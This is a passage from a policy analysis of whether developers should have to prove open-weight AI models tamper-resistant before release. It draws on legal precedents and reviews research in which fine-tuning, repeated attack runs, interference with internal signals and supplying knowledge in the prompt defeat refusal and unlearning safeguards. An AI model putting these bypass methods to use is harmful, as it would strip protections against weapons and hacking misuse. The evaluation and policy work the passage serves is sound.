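Because a release cannot be undone, publishing requires even more confidence in the low estimate. If another year of testing would reveal which estimate is correct, and the delay would cost a quarter of the benefit, or $0.5 billion, waiting is better than publishing at once for anyone less than about 97% sure of the low estimate. The delay is justified only if people use the year to run better tests or improve the safeguards.

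The burden of proof may not matter if the potential catastrophe is smaller. If the worst plausible misuse is a wave of hacking that costs $50 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 25. The whole range of estimates lies below that, so the developer can show that publishing is worthwhile even on the most pessimistic one. But if H is $100 trillion, the break-even probability is 1 in 50,000, and no estimate in the range would justify release. Because anyone can make the case against release by assuming a large enough H, a regulator should have to defend its value with a specific account of who would do what with the model. The answer also changes if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, because this release would then add less benefit and less risk.

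Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk accumulate over many releases. Twenty releases at exactly the break-even probability would carry about a 4% chance of at least one catastrophe. They would also bring twenty times the benefit of one release, so expected gains and losses would still balance. Accumulation is therefore an additional argument only for people who would give up some expected benefit to avoid a disaster, though many people would do so to avoid a trillion-dollar one.

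### Drugs and pesticides

Medicines are the most familiar example of putting the burden of proof on the maker. Under a 1938 US law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the regulator didn't object in time. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Since then, companies have had to show that a drug is both safe and effective, and wait for approval before selling it. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Few people call this a ban on drugs, partly because some drugs do pass and partly because people treat a failure as evidence about the drug.

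One difference weakens the comparison with drug approval. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, so they will approve a cancer treatment with terrible side effects if it prolongs life. A tamper-resistance requirement with a fixed pass mark doesn't count benefits, so a very useful model and a nearly useless one fail at the same score.

Drug trials also measure what happens to patients who take the medicine roughly as directed. Criminals can make methamphetamine from a common cold remedy, and governments respond by restricting sales, not by requiring a pill that no chemist can convert. Regulators do occasionally consider tampering. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve generic copies of the original OxyContin, a painkiller that users crushed and snorted, because the maker had introduced a harder-to-crush version. The new pill only had to be harder to abuse, a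 much easier standard than resisting every attempt.

Pesticides are a closer match, since they can harm wildlife and neighbours who didn't buy them. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976) that US pesticide law places the burden of establishing safety "at all times on the applicant and registrant". Anyone who asks the government to suspend a product must first present an affirmative case, and the company must then persuade the regulator that the product should stay on sale.

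The same sequence would suit AI models. The regulator would first show that a model exceeds the capability threshold, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards withstand tampering. Developers of models below the threshold would not have to prove anything. Pesticide makers bear the burden of proof even though the government can halt sales of a dangerous product. The government has no such remedy once weights are published, so the case for placing a similar burden on developers who publish them is, if anything, stronger.

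### The car-emission standards of 1970

The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 are a better precedent for a rule that nobody can yet meet than the drug and pesticide laws, because drug and pesticide makers could pass their tests when those laws took effect. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Equitable Growth (2016) describes the 1970 law as probably the most famous American example.

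Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% from 1970 levels in cars of the 1975 model year. A 90% cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, compared with about 8.7 and 87 grams for a car with no controls. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist, but most thought that only a legal requirement would make the industry develop it. EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* recounts that the industry called the standards technically impossible.

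Congress included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the 1975 limits by one year, but only if the extension was essential to the public interest and the companies had tried in good faith to meet the limits. Each carmaker that applied also had the burden of proving that effective technology was not available.

Five companies applied in 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all. Of the 500 test cars he had data on, only one had met the limits, and none had driven the 50,000 miles for which the law required compliance. But his staff predicted that Ford, Chrysler and General Motors could all comply. They took emissions measured at 4,000 miles, multiplied them by an estimated rate of deterioration and adjusted for other factors such as lead in the fuel. They based the prediction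 on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car that combined the company's engine with a converter tested mainly on Fords.

The appeals court sent the decision back in February 1973. Leventhal wrote for the majority that the companies had met their burden by producing real test results, and that the EPA could override those results only by showing that its method of prediction was reliable. He said that the standard of proof must reflect the "nature and consequences of risk of error". Mistakenly refusing an extension could disrupt an industry on which roughly one in seven American jobs depended, while granting an unnecessary one would do modest damage, because 1974-model cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars.

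An EPA official had argued that a mistaken refusal was the only error the agency could correct, since it could relax the standard later. Leventhal was not persuaded, because relaxing the standard late would punish Ford, which seemed to be ahead, for having equipped its factories to meet a limit its rivals would no longer have to meet.

Leventhal's method is more useful here than his result. He asked which mistake would do more harm and whether anyone could undo it. The answers favoured the industry in the case of cars, but they favour the regulator when a model's weights could help start a pandemic. His worry about Ford still applies. If one laboratory spends heavily on durable safeguards and the regulator then drops the requirement because the others have failed, the regulator has penalised the only company that complied.

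Ruckelshaus granted the extension on 11 April 1973. His decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. For California, which had about a tenth of national sales, he set limits of 0.9 and 9 grams. He judged these strict enough to make every manufacturer fit cars there with catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. He wanted the companies to learn to mass-produce the converters before they had to put them on every car.

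The EPA dates the first generation of converters to 1975 and says they significantly reduced emissions. But carmakers still had not met the original standards by 1977, and deadlines had slipped again, according to Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*. Congress eventually postponed the full hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. So the impossible rule did bring the technology into use, but several years late and only because the government relaxed it along the way.

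### Would an unmeetable rule produce better safeguards?

A requirement for tamper-resistant safeguards might speed up work that has already begun, as regulation did with the catalytic converter. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s, and that carmakers then spent years keeping emission controls off the market, in what the government called a conspiracy. In 1967 the health secretary told Congress that the technology tended to meander "until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". The 1970 law mainly made companies develop something they had neglected.

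The nearest equivalent for open weights is removing hazardous material from a model's training data. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that this can resist hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. A rule could push more developers to do it. Whether the method is good enough to pass depends on the experimental record.

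There are reasons to expect less from a tamper-resistance requirement than from the Clean Air Act. A catalytic converter only has to treat exhaust gas, while a safeguard has to withstand people who hold the weights and want to remove it. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* presents this as the central difficulty of the field. Some drivers removed their converters, but each affected the exhaust of only one car, whereas one person who strips a model's safeguards can upload the result for everyone to use.

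Carmakers also had to solve the problem to stay in business, because a company that failed the emissions test could not sell its cars. An AI developer that fails the tampering test can keep the weights private and charge for access, which may well be more profitable. The rule would put real pressure only on developers whose business or principles depend on open release, and those developers often have less money for research. A government that wanted the rule to produce better safeguards would probably have to pay for some of the research. It could also require closed models to resist tampering in case they are stolen, which would give the richest laboratories a reason to work on the problem.

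The government could not have carried out its threat against the carmakers in full. Leventhal wrote that the power to shut down the industry would "undoubtedly never be exercised", given the jobs at stake. If the technology was late, the government would move the deadline. It would not have to do so for open weights, because the economy would keep running on hosted models and weaker open ones. This makes the threat more credible, but a temporary prohibition could also easily become permanent.

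Ruckelshaus could start with California, too. A regulator can't try out published weights on a tenth of the market first.

### Three objections

The most common objection is that nobody can prove a negative, because however many attacks fail, the next one might succeed. This would defeat a rule that required proof that safeguards resist every possible attack, but a requirement with a fixed attack budget covers only attacks within that budget.

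Leventhal acknowledged that proving a "negative averment" is often very hard, yet the carmakers met their burden by handing over all the data they had. He applied the ordinary civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. A developer could likewise hand over the results of serious attacks by independent teams, and the regulator would need a reasoned basis for rejecting them.

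But "more likely than not" is a low standard when the possible harm is enormous. In the trillion-dollar example, publishing made sense only for someone at least 90% sure of the low estimate. Failed attacks on a safeguard may not justify that much confidence, since Tse and colleagues warn that the usual evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. So the objection is wrong about what a sensible rule would require, but it is right that developers will struggle to provide convincing evidence.

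A second objection is that people in open societies don't usually need permission to publish, and a government that wants to stop them has to justify doing so. American free-speech law may give weights some protection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply, in effect, that there are already exceptions, since scientists don't openly share protocols for making bioweapons. A model also does more than a document can, because it answers follow-up questions and corrects its user's mistakes.

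The comparison with bioweapon protocols is limited because withholding a general-purpose model also withholds all its harmless uses. This is a good reason to keep the threshold high and the list of dangers short, so that freedom to publish remains the default for nearly all models.

The last objection is that people are also harmed when they go without a benefit. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology. Drug regulation shows how officials can neglect this kind of loss. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than patients killed by a bad one, so an official who fears blame has a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

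The expected-cost calculation includes these losses as b, but a rule with only a pass mark leaves them out. Congress dealt with a similar problem by adding the escape hatch, and Leventhal thought that a limited exception made a strict rule easier to enforce. A tamper-resistance requirement could also have an exemption for a model that narrowly fails but would do a great deal of good. It would have to be much narrower than the one for cars, because weights published under it would stay public permanently. The carmakers' extension lasted a year, after which the limits could tighten again.

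## Whether any safeguard now survives determined fine-tuning

The ban argument rests on the empirical claim that no existing safeguard keeps a dangerous model at or below the pass mark once a capable attacker has worked on it. Researchers have spent several years building safeguards and breaking one another's. Their results depend heavily on whether a safeguard trains a model not to reveal dangerous knowledge or keeps that knowledge out of the model entirely.

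### Training a model against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training gives way after a handful of fine-tuning steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to do better with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with a conventional safeguard that scrambles the model's handling of a hazardous subject, such as bioweapons. The developer then simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model briefly on hazardous text, measures how much of the dangerous ability has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. This cycle repeats hundreds of times. In words, the training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

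> λ₁ × (dangerous ability recovered by simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (general ability lost)

The developer chooses the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, and a larger λ₁ buys more resistance at the expense of usefulness.

The results depend heavily on how the developer scores a simulated attack. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. Attacks on the resulting model failed for the first few steps and then succeeded. TAR instead rewards the model for staying as uncertain as possible about hazardous text throughout the attack.

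Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is closely related to dangerous material but not dangerous itself. Guessing scores about 25%. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks. RMU is an older method of "unlearning", which is further training intended to remove knowledge from a finished model.

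| Subject and safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous questions before attack | Hazardous questions after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, none | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security, none | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
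| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU seemed almost as good as TAR before the models were attacked, but TAR held up much better on average under attack. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7 to 13 percentage points, a loss few developers would accept in a product that has to compete with others.

The claims for TAR also became weaker between versions of the paper. In the 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that the safeguards survived "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, up to 5,000, and called tamper resistance "a tractable problem". In the 2025 conference version, they wrote "hundreds of steps" and said only that progress was possible. Their example of a reasonable limit on the attacker was 1,000 to 5,000 steps in the preprint and 500 in the conference version.

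### Repeating the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks on a model that TAR's developers had released. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run.

In the original results, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the biosecurity score only to about 45%. In the repeat runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, well within the resistance claimed in the preprint but twice the 500-step example in the later version.

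TAR's developers reported averages, but an attacker cares about the best attempt. If each run succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in five, that chance is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. A tamper-resistance requirement limits the highest dangerous ability that any attack within the budget can draw out, so an average of 35% over 26 attacks doesn't establish that a model would pass. Qi and colleagues add that in biosecurity, 20 of the preprint's 28 "adversaries" used the same fine-tuning approach on the same data with different settings.

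They also found that the safeguard had not removed the knowledge from the model, because fine-tuning on text that the safeguard was not supposed to affect restored much of the model's bioweapons score. An earlier public version of the TAR model scored about 25% on questions in the benchmark's standard format and more than 45% on the same questions in an ordinary chat format. The developers' next version closed that gap but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

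A rival method, RepNoise, did no better. It pushes the model's internal representations of harmful requests towards random noise, and its developers reported that a treated model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks, some runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Tse and colleagues cite later work in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods.

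Qi and colleagues say both methods were worthwhile early efforts and might still increase the resources some attacks need. But defences generally do worse in outsiders' tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that the best fine-tuning and unlearning defences last only several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

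### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B with special defences, including TAR. For each model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score, a measure of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. An automatic grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

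Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Without the limit on lost ability, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but retained little knowledge. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the software optimized for harmfulness alone.

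TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the clearest benefit among the five defended models. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version. About 8 points of that 27-point gap came from answers that didn't follow the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The loss is much larger than the one TAR's developers had measured on an easier test.

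Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, which makes a model nearly useless, but the attacks still mostly worked.

The defences did better when the attack was weak. In one experiment, the attacker had at most 64 steps, and only 2% of the training data was harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned for this situation, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration ended at 0.82 or higher. The weak attack resembles a company that fine-tunes a model for its own business and doesn't notice some harmful material in the data. Protection against that is worth having, because Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning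 can weaken refusals, but such protection does little to stop someone who is trying to remove them.

Most of these models had eight billion weights or fewer. Two preliminary tests suggest that larger models don't resist fine-tuning any better. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, both higher than the eight-billion-weight models in their families under comparable attacks.

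A high score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous in the way regulators care about. An eight-billion-parameter model may agree to explain a weapon but explain it badly. This hardly weakens the critics' case about refusals, because removing a refusal gives the attacker access to whatever the model can already do, and a model above the capability threshold can, by definition, do something dangerous.

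### Attacks that involve no training

Fine-tuning isn't the only threat, and other attacks can take fewer resources. Someone who runs a model on their own machine controls everything the model receives and can interfere with its internal signals as it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested such methods on three models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its original training; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B with a "self-destructive" safeguard. Harmful responses increased substantially, even though the safeguards were meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning.

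These are small models, and the finding is about their willingness to answer, not their expert knowledge. But the attacks require no fine-tuning, so if a rule defined the attacker's budget only in fine-tuning steps, a model could pass the test even though its safeguards can be removed without any training.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Every safeguard described so far is meant to control a model that already has the dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from acquiring it. They searched the training data for documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this check and discarded every flagged document, about one in twelve of all training documents. The filtering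 used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original questions, so the team first dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. The team saw no loss in their performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

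The filtered models resisted an attack of 10,000 fine-tuning steps on about 300 million tokens of specialist biology text, lasting more than ten times as long as defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the filtered-out knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

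Interfering with the filtered models' internal signals raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but did not help when the models couldn't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the interference made the models better at guessing, rather than restoring biology knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data.

This is the best published evidence against the critics' premise, but as with TAR, the people who built the safeguard also ran the attacks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A developer who uses filtering still has to test the finished model by attacking it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes that point in its title.

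### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove

A model that refuses to explain a procedure may still contain the information needed to explain it. The attacker then only has to train away the refusals, and a few examples of compliance can be enough because the model already answers millions of harmless questions. If the model never learned the procedure, it can comply and still get it wrong, so the attacker has to supply the facts.

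The main obstacle for an attacker is therefore data rather than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, consistent with the earlier estimate of about $200 for 10,000 steps. They concede that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run several thousand more.

Suitable text for those steps could be expensive to obtain. The attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 research documents, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Its creators reported that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert input. Nobody has yet measured how much hazardous text an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. An attacker who already has a library of accurate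 weapons protocols may also have less need for the model.

The protection seems to apply to precise knowledge but not to general dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. Their explanation is that rudeness, or willingness to obey a bad request, doesn't depend on particular facts. A model can learn either trait from almost anywhere, whereas the details of a virology technique appear in a small fraction of documents.

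Filtering training data has a mixed record even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it works best when a developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics. In one analysis of gpt-oss, OpenAI's filtering was ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure why. Larger models may also need stricter filtering, because they learn more from each example and may infer dangerous conclusions from harmless text. It is still unclear whether filtering can limit a model's hacking ability at all.

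### When the user supplies the text

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one twice, once alone and once with a research abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstract. A person with the weights could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

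Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but every defence failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the text. The team also tried to teach models false biology by mixing deliberately corrupted documents into the training data. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

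How much a gap in the model's memory matters depends on what the model adds to the text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without help from AI. That is a fair reply if the abstract already gives the answer, but a weaker one if the user needs help choosing among fifty papers, reconciling them and working out why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and suggest that a model with no background in a subject may be at a similar disadvantage to a novice. They know of no direct test of this in large models. Tse and colleagues are more pessimistic, because the better a model learns from its prompt, the less protection a gap in its memory provides.

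### Modules that a developer can delete

With filtering, a company that wants one model with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way. The research company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic, and Dario Amodei cited it as a promising route to safer open weights.

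A method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, but the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the modules. Deleting them leaves a model that behaves much as if it had never seen the virology text. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the modules before publishing rather than just switch them off, because anyone could switch them back on.

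The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with Lisp standing in for a specialised body of code. Removing the modules disabled those subjects nearly as well as filtering did, with little loss elsewhere, and withstood malicious fine-tuning about as well. After conventional unlearning, by contrast, fine-tuning restored the model almost to the level of one trained on everything. GRAM produced all five combinations of subjects in one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

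Roland and colleagues also withheld the subject labels from half of the training data. GRAM then isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, because unlabelled virology text still tended to end up in the virology modules, whereas filtering can't remove sensitive text that hasn't been identified. This could matter in practice, since anyone sorting billions of documents is likely to leave some of them unlabelled.

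However, the team fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they describe this attack as modelling "a limited adversary". They expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the missing ability, even from a filtered model.

Their measure of forgetting is also easy to misread. It is the fraction of training an ordinary model needs to predict text on the subject equally well. In an early test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one deleted topic and filtering scored 0.65. The filtered model had never seen stories on that topic, yet it predicted them as well as an ordinary model almost two-thirds of the way through training, presumably because predicting a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. A similar score on virology papers would be weak evidence of whether someone could use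 the model to make a virus.

Roland and colleagues tested models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, and found that removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones, which is a problem for a regulator because its threshold concerns absolute ability. When the research came out in July 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to its production models, and Roland and colleagues had not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. The cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the shared part of the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone can separate hacking from programming.

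### How AI assistance changes the attacker

Measuring an attack by its training steps and dollar cost leaves out the skill it requires. Fine-tuning a large model used to mean preparing data, operating training software on rented machines, and working out why a run had failed. AI coding assistants can now do much of this for a person who only describes the goal. They are also well suited to work that takes repeated attempts more than insight. Qi and colleagues got past TAR partly by running the same attacks again, and Hossain and colleagues used software that one script could launch to choose the settings.

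This is an inference from what the work involves, and a trial comparing novices with and without AI help would be better evidence. The change may also matter less than it seems to for refusals, because one skilled person could always upload a model with its refusals removed for everyone else to use. It matters more where each attacker has to do some of the work, such as adapting a model to an unusual purpose or connecting it to a private collection of documents.

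An AI assistant is least useful to an attacker for supplying facts that the model being fine-tuned lacks. An assistant without detailed knowledge of pathogens can write the training program but not accurate training data about pathogens. An assistant that has the knowledge and will share it could write both, but then the attacker could ask it about the weapon directly. Filtering such knowledge out of a model's training data therefore protects against AI-assisted novices better than training the model to refuse, as long as no other available model has that knowledge.

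### What "no method survives" means

The critics' premise is correct for trained refusals at any attack budget worth worrying about. Defences have held against a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on a little harmful data, and sometimes against several hundred. But repeated attempts, somewhat longer attacks or methods that involve no training have defeated them in models with one billion to 70 billion weights. Nothing in the results suggests larger models would fare better. A developer whose only safeguard is refusal should expect any model above the threshold to fail.

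At least one safeguard for biological knowledge, filtering the training data, has survived extensive fine-tuning. Filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters withstood 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, with no measured loss of general ability. They did not withstand an attacker who both fine-tuned them and gave them the relevant text. Whether they would pass a legal test therefore depends on whether the test allows the attacker to supply that text, and on how much a model given the text adds to what its user could do alone.

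No comparable result exists for hacking. The most useful models are good at programming, and nobody has shown how to keep that skill while durably removing the ability to attack software. The premise holds for hacking for now, and it may hold for longer than in biology.

The largest gap in the evidence on both sides is model size. The positive results come from models too small and too weak for a sensible threshold to cover. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Tse and colleagues add that work on mathematically verifiable safety limits, another hope for open models, has not reached frontier scale. No developer has publicly shown that a model above the threshold can keep its safeguards under a serious attack, so a rule that took effect today and set a demanding attack budget would probably block every such model.

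That doesn't show that none could pass, because hardly anyone has tried. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were a rare exception, and the altered model stayed below the company's high-risk threshold, which would make it exempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of these safeguards as a key gap in the evidence. The most informative experiment would be to train a much larger model on filtered data and give it to outside teams, with fresh specialist material and permission to use a search engine. This would be expensive, because if the filter missed something, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

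## Which models would be stopped, and who else would supply them

If hardly any safeguard would pass a demanding test today, the number of models a tamper-resistance requirement would stop depends on how many it covers. The benefit of stopping them depends on whether people who want a dangerous model can download an equally capable one from a country without the rule.

### How far open models trail closed ones

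Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

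Government testers have found larger gaps. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Developers' own comparisons can be more favorable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

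AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. But if open models stay about half a year behind, a threshold set at the level of today's best closed models would cover no open model now and probably the leading ones by mid-2027.

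### Models already over the line

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful benchmark for hacking ability. Anthropic limited its release in April 2026 because it could turn a software flaw into a complete, working attack without human help. In July, no open model was close to matching it. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In one of ten attempts, K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

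By September, however, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws and built an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

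AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open model to do so. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before releasing the weights. Outsiders can't tell how much this weakened the model's hacking without a version trained on the full data, but AISI's result fits earlier evidence that it is hard to remove hacking ability from a model that programs well.

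The table is a rough reading of these tests.

| Where the hacking threshold sits | Open models over it in July 2026 | Open models over it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Those two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None | Kimi K3.1 Pro and probably GLM-5.3 |
| The best closed models of December 2026 | None | None |

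A rule with a threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview would have stopped no open models in July, but the same rule would stop the world's strongest open models five months later.

That is still a handful of models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, and almost all of them would be exempt. But the few models the rule would cover are the ones people are most likely to choose over a closed model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version of a covered model also publishes a model above the threshold, so the rule has to specify whether each publisher must repeat the test. AI companies are not the only ones who publish such versions. In June 2026 the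 city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

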